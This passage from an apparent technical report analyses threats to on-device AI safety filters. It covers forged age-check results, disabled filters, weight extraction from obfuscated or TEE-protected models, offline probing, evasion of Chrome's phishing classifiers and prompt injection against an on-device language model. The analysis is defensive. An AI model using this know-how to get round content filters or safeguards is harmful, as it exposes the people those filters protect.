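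A low transfer rate is therefore not enough to show that a cloud filter is safe from someone who has studied the phone version. Testers should also give an attacker the phone model and a realistic number of server queries, and record how often the attacker succeeds. The attacker should get the same kind of answers as real users, because the attacks in the table use the server's exact scores, and an attacker who sees only verdicts often needs many more queries.

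## Planning for a disabled filter or a forged result

An attacker who controls the phone can skip the filter, replace the model or change its answer, so they may not need altered inputs or server queries.

When many attackers can tamper in this way, improving the filter's accuracy hardly changes how many of them succeed. Suppose a share $t$ of the people trying to get past a filter can tamper with it, and the filter misses a share $m$ of what the others try. The share who succeed is

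$$t + (1 - t)\,m$$

If 20% of attackers can tamper with the filter and it misses 4% of the rest, about 23% succeed. Cutting the miss rate to 1% lowers this only to about 21%, while halving the number of attackers who can tamper lowers it to about 14%. Training the model to resist altered inputs has the same limit, because it also reduces only the miss rate, $m$. Accuracy still matters against attackers who can't tamper, such as a stranger sending images to someone else's phone.

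A defender can plan for tampering by assuming that the filter on the attacker's phone always returns "allowed" and working out what would follow.

### Local effects and verdicts that a server relies on

Some filters guard features that run entirely on the phone. If an owner disables the filter on a local chatbot, the chatbot answers the forbidden request, and the provider never finds out and has no later chance to intervene.

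Other filters send their verdict to a server, which then unlocks something. An attacker may not have to touch the filter, because the server receives only a message and will accept a convincing fake.

*Age Assurance Online* (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper, 2026) distinguishes evaluation from enforcement. In an age check, evaluation means deciding whether the user is old enough, and enforcement means blocking users who aren't. If the device enforces the rule, a user can get around it by finding a device that doesn't. Switching devices helps less when a server enforces the rule on an account.

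| | Effect stays on the phone | Server relies on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Blurring an incoming image | Unlocking adult content for an account |
| What the attacker has to do | Skip the filter or ignore its verdict | Get the server to accept a false verdict |
| What one success affects | Usually one phone | The account, on any device |
| What the provider can do | Ship an update | Refuse, ask for other evidence or reverse the decision |

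### Discord's face checks

The chat service Discord enforces age limits on accounts but estimates a user's age from their face on the user's own device. This estimate controls some guardrail classifiers, though it isn't one itself because it assesses a person instead of content. According to Biometric Update's *Discord offers clarification on age assurance as users search for alternatives*, users may need to pass an age check before they can unblur media flagged by Discord's filters or turn those filters off. The UK plan to block nude images also lets adults lift the filter with an age check. In both cases, a false "adult" result lets a user get past the content filter without attacking the filter itself.

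Discord had a strong reason not to collect images of users' faces. In 2025, attackers broke into a customer-support system run by an outside company and accessed about 70,000 Discord users' identity documents, selfies and other sensitive data (EFF, 2026). Many users objected when Discord announced worldwide age checks in February 2026.

Later that month, Discord announced in *Getting Global Age Assurance Right* that it was postponing the rollout from March to the second half of the year. It also began requiring any partner that estimates age from faces to do so entirely on the user's device. Persona, a supplier Discord had tested in the UK in January, did not meet this requirement. Discord promises that neither it nor its suppliers receive the face scan, and that it learns only the user's age group.

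Discord presented the delay as a response to users' concerns about privacy and choice, not to cheating. But cheating was already a problem. EFF wrote in February that the internet was full of stories of people bypassing face-based age tools, though it gave no figures, and such stories can cover quite different attacks. Rescorla and colleagues distinguish presentation attacks, which put something fake in front of the camera, from injection attacks, which bypass the camera and feed fake images to the software. They cite a presentation attack that fooled Discord's check.

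An attacker who forges the result of a face scan doesn't need a face at all, real or fake. *Discord Tests Wallet and Card Age Checks* (Gadget Review, 2026) names Incode as Discord's new supplier of on-device face scans. Incode (2026) says that the face stays on the device, but that its server analyses metadata (information about the check other than the face itself) to prevent injection attacks and tampering with results.

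Incode also reports that it stopped more than a million face attacks in 2026, using the same models it can now run on devices. The figure is weak evidence about tampering because it leaves out the attacks that succeeded and doesn't show how the models perform when the attacker controls the device.

### The September rollout

Discord began its delayed rollout on 22 September (Washenko, 2026, *Discord rolls out its revised age verification policy*). It now starts with account signals, such as how long an account has existed and which kinds of communities its owner has joined. Discord says that these signals place users in age groups about as accurately as biometric checks, and that more than 90% of users won't have to confirm their age.

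Account signals make a forged face result less important, because Discord holds the records and a user can't edit them by modifying the app. Rescorla and colleagues point out that people can escape this kind of estimate by opening a new account with no history. Discord deals with this by leaving new accounts unconfirmed and without access to adult content until it has enough information or the user passes another check.

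The other checks include a credit card and an age range supplied by Apple or Google. The payment company Stripe confirms that the card belongs to an adult, so the result doesn't depend only on software on the user's phone, though a teenager can still borrow a parent's card.

The 90% figure is better evidence that the checks inconvenience few people than that they are secure. The remaining users could number almost 20 million, and a teenager who wants adult access has a good reason to try the optional checks. A threat model should therefore estimate how common forgery is among people who take a check rather than among all users.

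### Privacy takes evidence away from the server

If a supplier received the video of a user's face, it could estimate the user's age again on its own server, look for signs of forgery and compare the video with earlier attempts. If its server receives only the word "adult", an honest result and a forged one look the same.

An attacker can send a fake video, so sending the video would not solve the problem. Rescorla and colleagues report that even the best commercial detector misses about 30% of still-image deepfakes (realistic AI-generated fakes). A provider that keeps faces on the device gives up a test that is imperfect but would still catch many fakes and would run where the attacker can't switch it off.

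Repeated attempts create a similar conflict. Face estimates vary with lighting, expression and hairstyle, so someone who looks almost old enough may pass on another try. In an Australian trial, Yoti's system classified about 25% of 17-year-olds as over 18. A provider could record who has failed and limit their attempts, but people who fail are more likely to be children, so protecting children this way would mean keeping a record of them.

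An on-device check could count attempts on the phone, but a modified app could reset the count or leave attempts out. Discord says its suppliers cannot connect a check to a Discord account. This protects users' anonymity but makes it harder for a supplier to notice repeated attempts from the same account. Discord could still count how many checks each account starts.

Metadata is a compromise that lets the server learn something about the device and the check without seeing the face. But if the app collects the metadata, someone who modifies the app may be able to falsify that too, so the server needs some evidence that the app can't produce by itself.

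### Attestation, step by step

Attestation provides this kind of evidence. It is a signed statement, backed by the device's hardware, about the software running on the device. Apple's version for app developers is called App Attest. Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026) and Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* describe the process:

1. The app asks the phone to create a pair of keys. The private key, which makes signatures, stays in the Secure Enclave, an isolated part of Apple's chips. The public key can check those signatures but can't make them.
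2. The developer's server sends a challenge, a random value that it uses only once. The attestation has to include this value, so an attacker can't submit an old one.
3. The phone sends Apple a record of its hardware's properties from when it started up. Apple's service checks the record and returns an attestation for the key, with certificates that lead back to Apple.
4. The app forwards the attestation to the developer's server. The server checks the certificates, the challenge and the app's identity, which includes a code for the developer who signed the app. If someone else modifies the app and signs it again, this code changes.
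5. When the app later sends something important, such as a verdict, the phone signs the message with the private key. Each signature includes a counter, and the server rejects a message if the counter hasn't gone up.

Since iOS 27, the attestation also includes the app's version and how the app reached the phone, for example through the App Store or as a test release. Macs gained App Attest with macOS 27, and on them the server can check that two of the system's main protections were on.

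Google offers a similar service for Android. Its *Overview of the Play Integrity API* says the service helps a developer check whether a request comes from the genuine app, installed by Google Play, on a certified Android device. On Android 13 and later, every verdict requires evidence from the hardware. This evidence depends on a key that Google places in the phone's protected key storage, according to Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*. Google reports only on the app and the device, and the developer's server decides whether to accept the request.

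### What attestation can't prove

Suppose Discord's server received a signed message containing the result "adult". With App Attest, the signature would be good evidence that the message came from the genuine app on a real Apple device, and that nobody had changed it on the way. It would not prove that the person in front of the camera was an adult.

In a presentation attack, the phone, the app and the camera can all be genuine. Attestation then has nothing to detect, because the only fake thing is outside the phone. Attestation is more useful against injection attacks. Rescorla and colleagues explain that a server can use it to reject a cloned app that replaces the camera's video with a fake. Even then, the server is inferring from the unmodified software that the video is real. If an attacker has changed the operating system without attestation detecting it, the genuine app may receive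 false input.

Apple warns that a compromised device could still pass attestation and supply valid attestations to modified apps on other devices. To help developers notice this, it offers a fraud metric, an approximate count of the keys an app has had attested on one device over the past 30 days. The count might be three for a phone whose owner has reinstalled the app twice, and about 200 for a phone that supplies attestations to 200 modified apps.

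The metric is therefore suited to finding someone who sells or shares forged results. But an owner who compromises one phone to unlock one account may show only one key, like any other user. This means attestation can limit how far an attack spreads even when it can't stop the first success.

Apple advises developers not to block people based on the fraud metric alone, because reinstalling an app or restoring a phone also raises the count. If an attestation fails, Apple suggests limiting what the user can do and monitoring the account more closely. This advice suits an age check well because the service can keep adult content locked and offer the user another way to prove their age. An honest adult would lose some time but keep the account.

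Attestation also excludes people who install their own version of Android, because they can't produce the attestation that the server expects, even if they have no intention of cheating. Rescorla and colleagues say that, in practice, requiring a trustworthy camera limits face estimation to Apple's mobile devices and Android devices that work with Play Integrity. Web browsers have no equivalent, though Google proposed one in 2023 and later abandoned it. If a service requires attestation in its phone app but accepts an unattested result from a browser, an attacker can use the browser.

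Attestation helps much less when a filter's effect stays on the phone, because there may be no server to check the result. If the app checks its own attestation, someone who has modified the app can also remove that check. For this reason, Apple tells developers to validate attestations on their server.

### Binding the model to the app

Developers can also try to make the app and the model check each other. Huang and colleagues describe MMGuard, a research tool that does this for Android apps. It changes the model to work properly only with a key derived from information about the app and its owner, including the app's signature. If someone copies the model into a different app, the key is wrong and the model's predictions become useless.

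MMGuard also protects the model from changes. When the app starts, it calculates a hash of the model and stops loading the model if the hash doesn't match the expected value. Unlike NeuralHash, this hash is meant to reveal even the smallest change. The check would detect an attacker who replaced the filter with a model that approves everything but left the rest of the app alone.

MMGuard automatically protected 37 of the 43 apps in its evaluation, or 86%. Most of the failures involved models or operations that it didn't support, so a developer with an unusual filter would need to test compatibility first. It also added 449 milliseconds to start-up on average, an increase of 50% to 69%. That delay matters little if the filter stays loaded for hours, but users might notice it if the phone reloads the filter for each incoming photo.

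MMGuard protects a model by making it stop working. This is a good deterrent against stealing a translation model, because the thief wants it to work. But an owner trying to escape a guardrail benefits when the filter stops working, provided the rest of the app still runs. The developer therefore also has to make the app fail closed, which means that it withholds the image or the chatbot's answer whenever the filter returns no valid verdict. The drawback is that an honest user loses the feature whenever the filter crashes.

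The rule to fail closed, the hash check and the code that produces MMGuard's key are all part of the app. Huang and colleagues list this as an open problem, since an attacker can study client-side code, change it and repackage the app. Rescorla and colleagues conclude that disguised code on an open device is "generally not effective" against injection attacks, and they cite research that found straightforward weaknesses in one commercial age-estimation system for the web.

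A threat model can reasonably assume that MMGuard will stop malware that can overwrite a model file but can't change the app. It should not assume that MMGuard will stop a skilled owner, or anyone who installs a modified app that a skilled owner has published.

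## Choosing protections for a model on the device

A developer can't stop a skilled owner from changing the app, but can make the model inside it harder to copy. This mainly protects other people, because an owner can skip the filter without having its weights, but the weights greatly help someone crafting images to get past the filters on strangers' phones.

Encrypting the model file is the protection that takes the fewest resources. Obfuscating the model, splitting it between ordinary and isolated hardware, and running all of it in a TEE generally take more. Watermarking helps the model's owner recognise a stolen copy but doesn't hide the model. Hiding the weights is pointless if the filter is an unmodified public model.

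### Encrypting the stored file

Encryption protects the model file but not the decrypted copy in memory, so it mainly stops people who unpack apps in bulk and collect whatever models they find.

Decrypting the weights takes little time. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports decrypting the 8 GB of weights in an 8-billion-parameter language model in 0.9 seconds on a small development board. At that speed, decrypting the phone version of Shieldstral would take about a quarter of a second each time the phone loaded it.

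Where the developer keeps the key matters too, because anyone who analyses an app can look for a key written into its code. In the TZ-LLM design, a second, hardware-protected key encrypts the model's key, and only the TEE's operating system can decrypt the model's key. But if the TEE then passes the decrypted model to an ordinary app, the attacker can copy the weights without needing either key.

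### Obfuscation and the need for a correct answer

Obfuscation makes a model harder to read without changing its outputs. *ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that gives layers meaningless names, moves the weights from the model file into program code, and adds fake layers and connections. This stops programs that expect a standard model format from reading the model.

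The tool did not change any outputs in tests on ten image models. Processing 1,000 inputs took 110.2 seconds on average instead of 108.8, about 1% longer. Memory use rose from 62.2 to 74.8 MB, about 20%. The relative increase was larger for small models, at 60% for a fruit-recognition model compared with 7% for the largest model tested. The software that developers ship also grew by between 3.2 and 59.8 MB. These measurements come from a workstation, so a developer should repeat them on a phone.

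The tool also rebuilds the software library that runs the model. A developer who improves the filter may therefore have to release a new version of the app instead of just a new model file, which could delay fixing a known weakness.

The main limit on secrecy is that the obfuscated model still has to give the right answer. Suppose a tiny model multiplies its input $x$ by 3 in one layer and by 4 in the next, giving $12x$. The developer can store false weights, such as 50 and 60, but the software has to restore 3 and 4 before it runs the calculation. An attacker who watches the calculation sees the restored weights.

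Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *DynaMO*, measured how serious this is. By observing obfuscated models as they ran, they recovered 98.76% of the weights on average, in 5 to 20 minutes per model. They then built a defence, also called DynaMO, that never restores the original weights. It changes the weights in one layer and compensates in a later one. In the tiny model, it might store 6 and 2:

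$$2 \times (6x) = 4 \times (3x) = 12x$$

With DynaMO, the same attack recovered 52.52% of the weights overall, and between 25% and 69% depending on the model. Average memory use was 28.1% higher than for the unprotected models. Most of that increase came from the older obfuscation that DynaMO builds on, which raised memory from 58.4 to 72.8 MB; DynaMO added another 2 MB. On a Xiaomi phone, the protected models took about 1% longer to run than the originals.

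The drop to 52.52% probably overstates the protection for a guardrail. The researchers designed their attack for older kinds of obfuscation, and an attacker who knew about DynaMO might recover more. They also counted only weights that matched the originals, which matters to a company protecting its trade secrets, but someone trying to evade a filter doesn't need the originals. A model with the weights 6 and 2 gives the same verdicts as one with 3 and 4, and its score has the same slope.

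Such an attacker would still have to work out what each layer does and how the layers connect. DynaMO makes this harder, reducing the share of layers that the attack identified correctly from 98.39% to 57.60%. Obfuscation is therefore better seen as a way to delay an attacker than to keep the model secret.

### Splitting the model

A phone's TEE usually has little memory and often can't use the AI chip, so running a large model there is slow. Split designs keep a sensitive part of the model in the TEE and run the rest on ordinary hardware.

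The protected part of a model can be tiny. Huang and colleagues describe NNSplitter, which keeps 0.002% of a model's weights in protected hardware. A copy of only the exposed part had an accuracy of 10%. For a filter with 3 billion parameters, 0.002% would be 60,000 weights.

Other designs disguise the weights before sending the heavy calculations to an ordinary chip, and the TEE then corrects the results. In one such design, ArrowCloak, this correction took about 41% of the running time. TensorShield instead tries to identify the most revealing parts of a model and protects only those. It ran up to 25 times as fast as earlier TEE-based methods, although the developer first had to spend between 23 minutes and 1 hour 25 minutes profiling the hardware.

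Some split designs leak, for example through the comparison with public weights described earlier. Wang and colleagues discuss a design that resists this comparison by training the model so that its private parts stay in the TEE. But the developer has to modify the model, and some of its weights remain outside the TEE.

Many designs that disguise weights don't work with quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. One later design does, but it requires special training. Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 and the phone version of Shieldstral both depend on quantization to fit on a phone. A developer considering a split design should therefore check that it works with the quantized filter, and have it tested by someone who knows which public model the filter came from.

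### Running the whole model in a TEE

Most phones with Arm processors have a trusted execution environment (TEE) based on TrustZone. Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2020) describes two environments that the hardware isolates from each other on one chip. The normal one runs Android or a similar operating system and the user's apps. The trusted one runs a much smaller set of programs, so attackers have fewer weaknesses to exploit. Software in the normal environment can't read the trusted environment's memory, even if an attacker has taken over the operating system.

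Running a language model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) is difficult. In a simple version that Wang and colleagues built, preparing the model and loading its 8 GB of weights added 11.6 seconds. Processing a 512-token prompt then took 164 seconds because the TEE couldn't use the AI chip.

TZ-LLM reduces the loading delay by fetching and decrypting the weights for later layers while the earlier layers are running. It also lets the TEE share the AI chip with the normal operating system. The software that controls this chip is normally about 60,000 lines of code, and adding all of it to the TEE would create many new places for mistakes. TZ-LLM adds only about 1,000 lines and leaves scheduling and power management to the normal operating system.

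Compared with an unprotected version, TZ-LLM took 5.2% to 28.3% longer to produce its first token and was 1.3% to 4.9% slower at producing the rest. The first-token delay matters more for a guardrail, since its whole answer may be a single "yes" or "no". The unprotected version also loaded its weights on demand, so the difference could be larger for a filter that normally stays in memory.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on a development board and had to change both the normal operating system and the TEE's. Apple or Google could make such changes for a filter built into the phone, but an ordinary app developer usually can't. Huang and colleagues find that phones still lack a widely adopted way for developers to run their models in a TEE without handling these details themselves.

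The threat model behind TZ-LLM is also too narrow for a guardrail. Wang and colleagues exclude attacks that only stop the model from running, because these don't reveal its weights. But an owner trying to escape a filter succeeds by stopping it. The normal operating system controls when the TEE can use the AI chip and supplies the model file, so an owner who controls that system can prevent the check. The app then has to withhold the unchecked content, and the owner may have modified the app as well.

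### What TEE makers promise about physical attacks

A phone's owner can open it and connect equipment to its circuits. Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks on memory from their threat model because TrustZone doesn't require the phone to encrypt its memory. Some designs add encryption. For example, Huang and colleagues describe GuardiaNN, which keeps the model encrypted in main memory and decrypts it only inside the trusted environment.

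The threat model for Trusted Firmware-A, an Arm-sponsored project that supplies basic software for TrustZone devices, includes attackers who use common equipment to tap the connections between chips. It excludes attackers who physically alter a chip or measure its power use. It covers the firmware's own resources, so a developer can't assume it also covers a filter's weights in main memory.

Server chip makers have published more detailed statements. Intel (2026) lists how well its two TEE technologies, SGX and TDX, protect memory. Intel answers "yes" throughout for software attacks, but claims much weaker protection against physical attacks.

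| What a physical attacker tries to do | Standard protection | With extra integrity checks |
|---|---|---|
| Read data | Partial | Partial |
| Change data | No | Partial |
| Put back old data | No | No |

Protection against reading is "partial" because the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result until the key changes. If a program keeps writing either "allowed" or "blocked" to one address, an observer sees only two encrypted values and can soon tell which is which. Intel therefore promises confidentiality only against someone who sees the encrypted data once. Weights are harder to recover this way than verdicts, because each 16-byte block can hold 32 four-bit weights, which have far too many possible combinations to list.

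In 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on server TEEs, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, which all use a device placed between the processor and its memory. The first two worked only with DDR4, an older type of memory, but TEE.fail works with DDR5 and so affects the latest Intel and AMD systems, as SecurityWeek reports. TEE.fail also broke attestation for Nvidia's graphics chips. This could matter even if nobody can read the weights directly, because a provider might send the model's key to any device that passes attestation.

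Neither chip maker disputes the findings. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats that such attacks are outside the scope of its protection. AMD gives the same reason for not planning a fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). However, according to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, the company released fixes in December 2025 for another out-of-scope flaw that requires physical access.

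Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The makers' exclusion of physical attacks is easier to defend for a server in a guarded building than for a phone. The attacks were on server chips, so they don't show that the same equipment would work on a phone. Still, a guardrail's attacker may own the device and have months to work on it, so a developer who relies on a TEE should ask the phone's maker for a written answer on whether it protects against physical attacks.

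A physical attack also needs to succeed only once. Arm's *Physical Security Solutions* warns that information extracted from one device can enable a large-scale software attack. Giving each user a different version of the filter would reduce this danger but not remove it.

### Watermarking a model to recognise stolen copies

A watermark is a hidden response that the owner builds into a model. For example, the model might always assign a particular label to images with a small square in one corner. If the owner suspects that another app contains a stolen copy, they can submit such images and check for that label, without seeing the other model's weights.

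*THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets an app store add watermarks to finished models, since many developers lack the expertise to do it themselves. It worked on 327 of 403 Android apps (81.14%). It failed on some of the others because they already had protections against modification or used unfamiliar decryption methods. The watermark can also reduce the model's accuracy. In the worst case, when the tool had no list of the model's labels, accuracy fell by up to 12.76%, which would be hard to accept in a safety filter.

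The watermark may not survive if a thief converts the model to another format or changes how the app handles inputs and outputs. It also works only if the owner can query the suspected copy. The owner can do this when a company sells a stolen filter, since customers must be able to use it, but not when someone studies a copy privately.

Watermarking a guardrail also takes more care than watermarking other models. If the hidden mark makes the filter approve an image, anyone who discovers the mark can add it to forbidden content. A mark that makes the filter block a harmless image is safer, although someone could use it to cause false alarms.

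### Hidden weights don't stop offline probing

None of these protections stops an owner from trying inputs in the app and seeing which ones the filter blocks. This works even if the weights stay hidden in the TEE, and the provider sees none of the attempts.

The delay a TEE adds hardly matters here. If each check took 28.3% longer, the highest figure for TZ-LLM, the 1,000 tries in the earlier example would take about 43 minutes instead of 33.

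Hiding the weights in a trusted execution environment (TEE) deprives the attacker of gradients and, if the TEE returns only verdicts, of exact scores. But Nayan and colleagues point out that an attacker who can't get past a TEE can still query the model and train an imitation on its answers. They also list a defence that makes such training harder by giving misleading answers, but a guardrail can hardly use it because each misleading answer would be a miss or a false alarm.

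The TEE could instead limit the number of checks, as a cloud provider can. But a filter that checks every photo in a gallery needs a high limit, and an attacker can use several phones. The provider also has no account to close.

### Matching the protection to the attacker

Since most of these protections buy time, their value depends on how often the provider replaces the model. Suppose it releases a newly trained filter every $U$ weeks, and copying each version takes an attacker $D$ weeks. The share of the time that the attacker has a copy of the current version is

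$$1 - \frac{D}{U}$$

If copying takes 3 weeks and a new filter comes out every 12 weeks, the attacker has a current copy 75% of the time. Releasing a new filter every 4 weeks would reduce this to 25%, and so would a protection that made copying take 9 weeks. These estimates are optimistic for the defender because attackers get faster with practice, some phones keep the old version, and some inputs crafted on an old filter still fool a new one.

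For a private filter in an ordinary app, encryption adds little enough overhead to use by default, and obfuscation is worth testing if the extra memory and slower updates are acceptable. A phone maker that builds a filter into the operating system has more reason to consider a TEE, because one copied model could affect millions of people. If the main concern is device owners who bypass the filter, money for any of these protections would be better spent elsewhere.

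| Protection | Holder escaping the filter | Person crafting inputs for other phones | Malware on a victim's phone | Company reusing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted file | Can skip the filter | Needs more time to copy the model | Little protection once the model is in memory | Can't take a usable model straight from the app files |
| Obfuscation | Can skip the filter | Needs more time, but can still test inputs | Finds the model harder to alter | Finds the model harder to convert and reuse |
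| Split model | Can skip the filter | Lacks exact gradients, unless the design leaks | Can't read the isolated part | Gets a poor copy, unless the design leaks |
| Whole model in a TEE | Can block the check or ignore the verdict | Lacks weights and gradients, but can still test inputs | Can't read or alter the running model, but may change the verdict afterwards | Probably needs a physical attack or a flaw in the TEE |
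| Watermark | No effect | No effect | No effect | Risks discovery if the owner can query the copy |

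## Dividing the checks between device and server

A provider can run some of the checks on a server that the attacker doesn't control, rather than relying only on protections for the model on the phone.

In a device-only arrangement, the device makes every decision. For example, Scam Detection in Google Messages and Google's Phone app warns users when a conversation starts to look like a scam, and Google (2025) says it uses on-device AI to keep conversations private. A server-only arrangement is an ordinary cloud filter. In a device-first arrangement, the device checks everything but sends only suspicious or doubtful items to the server for a final decision. With independent checks, the device and the server both examine every item, and either can block it.

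| Arrangement | What the provider sees | What works offline | What an attacker can study | How fast the provider can correct an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device only | Nothing, unless users report something | The whole filter | The whole filter | As each device updates |
| Server only | Every item | Nothing | The server's answers | At once |
| Device first | Items the device sends | The device's check | The device model, the rule for sending items, and the server's answers | At once on the server, but only for items that reach it |
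| Independent checks | Every item | The device's check | The device model and the server's answers | At once on the server, for every item |

"At once" means as soon as the provider has a better model or threshold ready. Noticing the error and finding a fix can take much longer.

### How two checks combine

Device-first and independent checks can use the same two models and still give very different results. Suppose the device model misses 4% of forbidden items and wrongly flags 10% of allowed ones. The server model misses 5% and wrongly flags 2%. In the device-first arrangement, a forbidden item gets through if either model misses it:

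$$0.04 + 0.96 \times 0.05 = 8.8\%$$

With independent checks, it gets through only if both models miss it:

$$0.04 \times 0.05 = 0.2\%$$

| | Device first | Independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden items that get through, with no attack | 8.8% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden items that get through if the attacker can always fool the device model | 100% | 5% |
| Allowed items blocked | 0.2% | 11.8% |

The 0.2% figures are optimistic because they assume the two models make unrelated mistakes. The 5% figure also assumes that inputs crafted to fool the device model don't fool the server's.

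The device-first arrangement works well when nobody is attacking, because it blocks few innocent items and sends the server little data. But an attacker who can fool the device model also bypasses the server's check. Apple's plan for NeuralHash had the same weakness. Independent checks prevent this, but they cause more false alarms and reduce privacy.

An owner who wants to escape the filter can modify the app to stop sending items to the server, without having to fool the device model. Device-first checking is therefore much better suited to filters that protect the owner from someone else.

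### Chrome's first phishing classifier

Google's Chrome browser has for more than ten years used a phishing filter that runs first on the user's device. Phishing sites imitate trusted pages, such as a bank's login page, to steal passwords. The user is the intended victim and wants the filter to work. The attacker is an outsider who can study the same filter in their own browser.

*Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (Liang, Su and colleagues, 2016) analysed the version Chrome used at the time. Chrome first compared a page's address with a blocklist of dangerous sites. If the address wasn't on the list, a classifier in the browser applied 2,130 weighted rules. Almost all of them looked for one to four features, such as a particular phrase or a numeric web address. Chrome added up the results and converted the total to a score with the same formula as Shieldstral, using the total where Shieldstral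 uses the gap between "yes" and "no".

One rule had a weight of about 2.52 and another −1.27. If a page fully matched the first rule and all its other rules added up to zero, it would score 0.93. If it also matched the second, it would score 0.78, still above the threshold of 0.5.

Google had tried to hide the features by storing only their hashes. But many were ordinary words and phrases, which are easy to guess, and a correct guess produces the same hash. The researchers fully recovered 1,807 rules (84.8%) and partly recovered another 196. A provider that hashes a guardrail's list of banned words can expect a similar result.

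With this knowledge, Liang and colleagues could alter all 100 phishing pages in their test so that Chrome let them through. Google's servers could not correct these mistakes, because Chrome contacted them only about pages that reached the threshold. The researchers concluded that protecting classifiers on users' devices was still an open problem.

### The image model and its proposed defences

Google later added a second classifier that judges a page by its appearance. *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (Miao, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. Chrome takes a screenshot, shrinks it to 48 by 48 pixels, enlarges it to 224 by 224 and passes it to a neural network of about 3 MB. The network computes one score for harmless pages and 18 for different types of phishing page, which probably correspond to companies that phishers often imitate. Each of the 18 scores has its own threshold.

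Altered versions of all 135 phishing pages in the evaluation evaded this model. The older classifier was still in use alongside it and was still vulnerable to the 2016 technique.

The researchers then tested two defences. They retrained the image model on 50 of the altered pages, and it recognised all of the other 85. They also tried smoothing each screenshot to remove small changes before the original model judged it. This restored detection for 92 of the 135 pages (68.1%).

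Both defences look useful against pages attackers have already made, but the test didn't include pages designed to evade the improved filter. Miao and colleagues accept that attackers can adapt, and recommend regular retraining. Google would also have to check for extra false alarms, because a model trained to recognise altered copies of a bank's login page might start to flag the real one.

### Three years of Chrome versions

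*Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* (Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues, 2024) tracked Chrome's phishing filter from version 79 to version 108. The researchers visited 300 known phishing sites in May 2020. The browser's classifier classified only 66% of them and correctly identified 14% of those as phishing, or about 28 sites.

The most common known reason for skipping a site was that the model failed to load, which accounted for 37% of the skipped sites, or roughly one in eight of the 300. Chrome also skipped some pages because extracting their features took longer than its half-second limit. A more accurate model would not have helped in any of these cases, so a provider needs to measure how often its filter actually runs as well as how accurate it is.

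A detection in one browser can protect other people. When the classifier flags a page, Chrome sends the page's address and some of its features to Google. If Google's servers also classify the page as phishing, they add it to the Safe Browsing blocklist, which Firefox, Safari and Opera also use.

To test this process, the researchers built harmless imitations of phishing sites and watched the blocklist for seven days. In May 2020, only one of the 175 sites they left for Chrome to discover reached the desktop blocklist, compared with 310 of the 315 they reported to Google themselves.

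By April 2023, Chrome was much better at discovering ordinary imitation login pages:

| Type of site, none reported to Google | Sites | On the blocklist within seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Login page, Standard Protection | 70 | 34 |
| Login page, Enhanced Protection | 35 | 23 |
| Login page with cloaking | 70 | 4 |
| No login form at first | 70 | 0 |

Standard Protection is Chrome's default setting. Enhanced Protection is optional and sends Google more data. Cloaking means showing a harmless page to the crawlers that security companies use to inspect websites automatically. Pourmohamad and colleagues couldn't see how Google's servers make decisions, but suspect that the servers may visit the site. If so, the server may have received the harmless version and overruled a browser that had loaded the real one.

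The blocklist was also slow. It contained none of the sites after 30 minutes and about 10% of the uncloaked login pages after an hour. For sites that Chrome discovered, the median delay was 110 minutes. Pages from a real campaign might reach the list sooner, because many people's browsers could report the same page.

### A language model on the device, a verdict from the server

That delay is a serious problem if, as Bawa, Lim and Lu (2025) report in *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome*, the average malicious site exists for less than 10 minutes. Most such sites would be gone before a 110-minute process finished. The three, who work on Chrome security at Google, describe a newer check that uses Gemini Nano, a language model that runs on the user's computer.

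Chrome 137 introduced the check in May 2025 for tech support scams, in which a fake virus warning persuades someone to pay for help or hand over control of their computer. It works as follows:

1. The page does something typical of these scams, such as using a browser function that can lock the keyboard.
2. Chrome gives the page's contents to Gemini Nano and asks it for security signals, such as what the page is trying to achieve.
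3. Chrome sends these signals to Google's Safe Browsing servers.
4. The servers combine the signals with other information about the site and make the final decision. If they judge the page likely to be a scam, Chrome shows a warning.

The browser renders the exact page the victim sees, which helps against cloaking. The server has information about the site that an attacker can't get by studying Chrome. Google's *Chrome 145 Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026) describe a similar division of work on Android, where the browser checks for visual signs of a scam and requests the verdict from Safe Browsing.

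Google (2022) already described this design, in which the browser runs basic checks and Google's servers then examine visual features from suspicious pages more closely. The main change is that the model on the device is now much more capable.

An attacker can still study the triggers in the first step and experiment with the language model. Bawa and colleagues say they are working with researchers on two possible attacks. One is prompt injection, in which text on the page gives the language model instructions that distort its answer. The other is timing bypass, which exploits when the check runs.

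A page that avoids the triggers may still be checked by the server, which would not have happened in 2016. Chrome sends the signals only for people who have chosen Enhanced Protection. According to Google's *Choose your Safe Browsing protection level in Chrome*, it also sends the address and a small sample of page content when these users visit a site. This makes the device and server checks closer to independent for them, although the server receives only part of each page. People with Standard Protection benefit from the new model indirectly, when Google adds the scams it finds this way to the blocklist.

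### What an update achieves

Chrome downloads its phishing models and their thresholds separately from the browser, so Google can replace a weak model without waiting for a new version of Chrome. The threshold for the older classifier was fixed at 0.5 until September 2020, then changed to about 0.9, then to 0.2, and then back to 0.5 as Google replaced the model.

Correction was slow even though delivery was fast. Pourmohamad and colleagues reported the filter's weaknesses to Google in February 2021 and found them unfixed that July. Their tests showed the clear improvement in blocklisting in April 2023. A threat model should count the time needed to notice an error, retrain the model and test the result, as well as the time to send out the file.

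Old crafted inputs can still work after an update. If a share $u$ of devices has updated and an input crafted on the old model fools the new one with probability $r$, it works on this share of all devices on average:

$$u\,r + (1 - u)$$

Nasr and colleagues found that 35% of inputs that fooled Magika also fooled a retrained version. At that rate, if 80% of devices have updated, an old input still works on 48% of all devices on average. Raising the share of updated devices to 95% reduces this only to 38%. At that point, the provider would gain more by making the new model differ more from the old one than by updating the last few devices.

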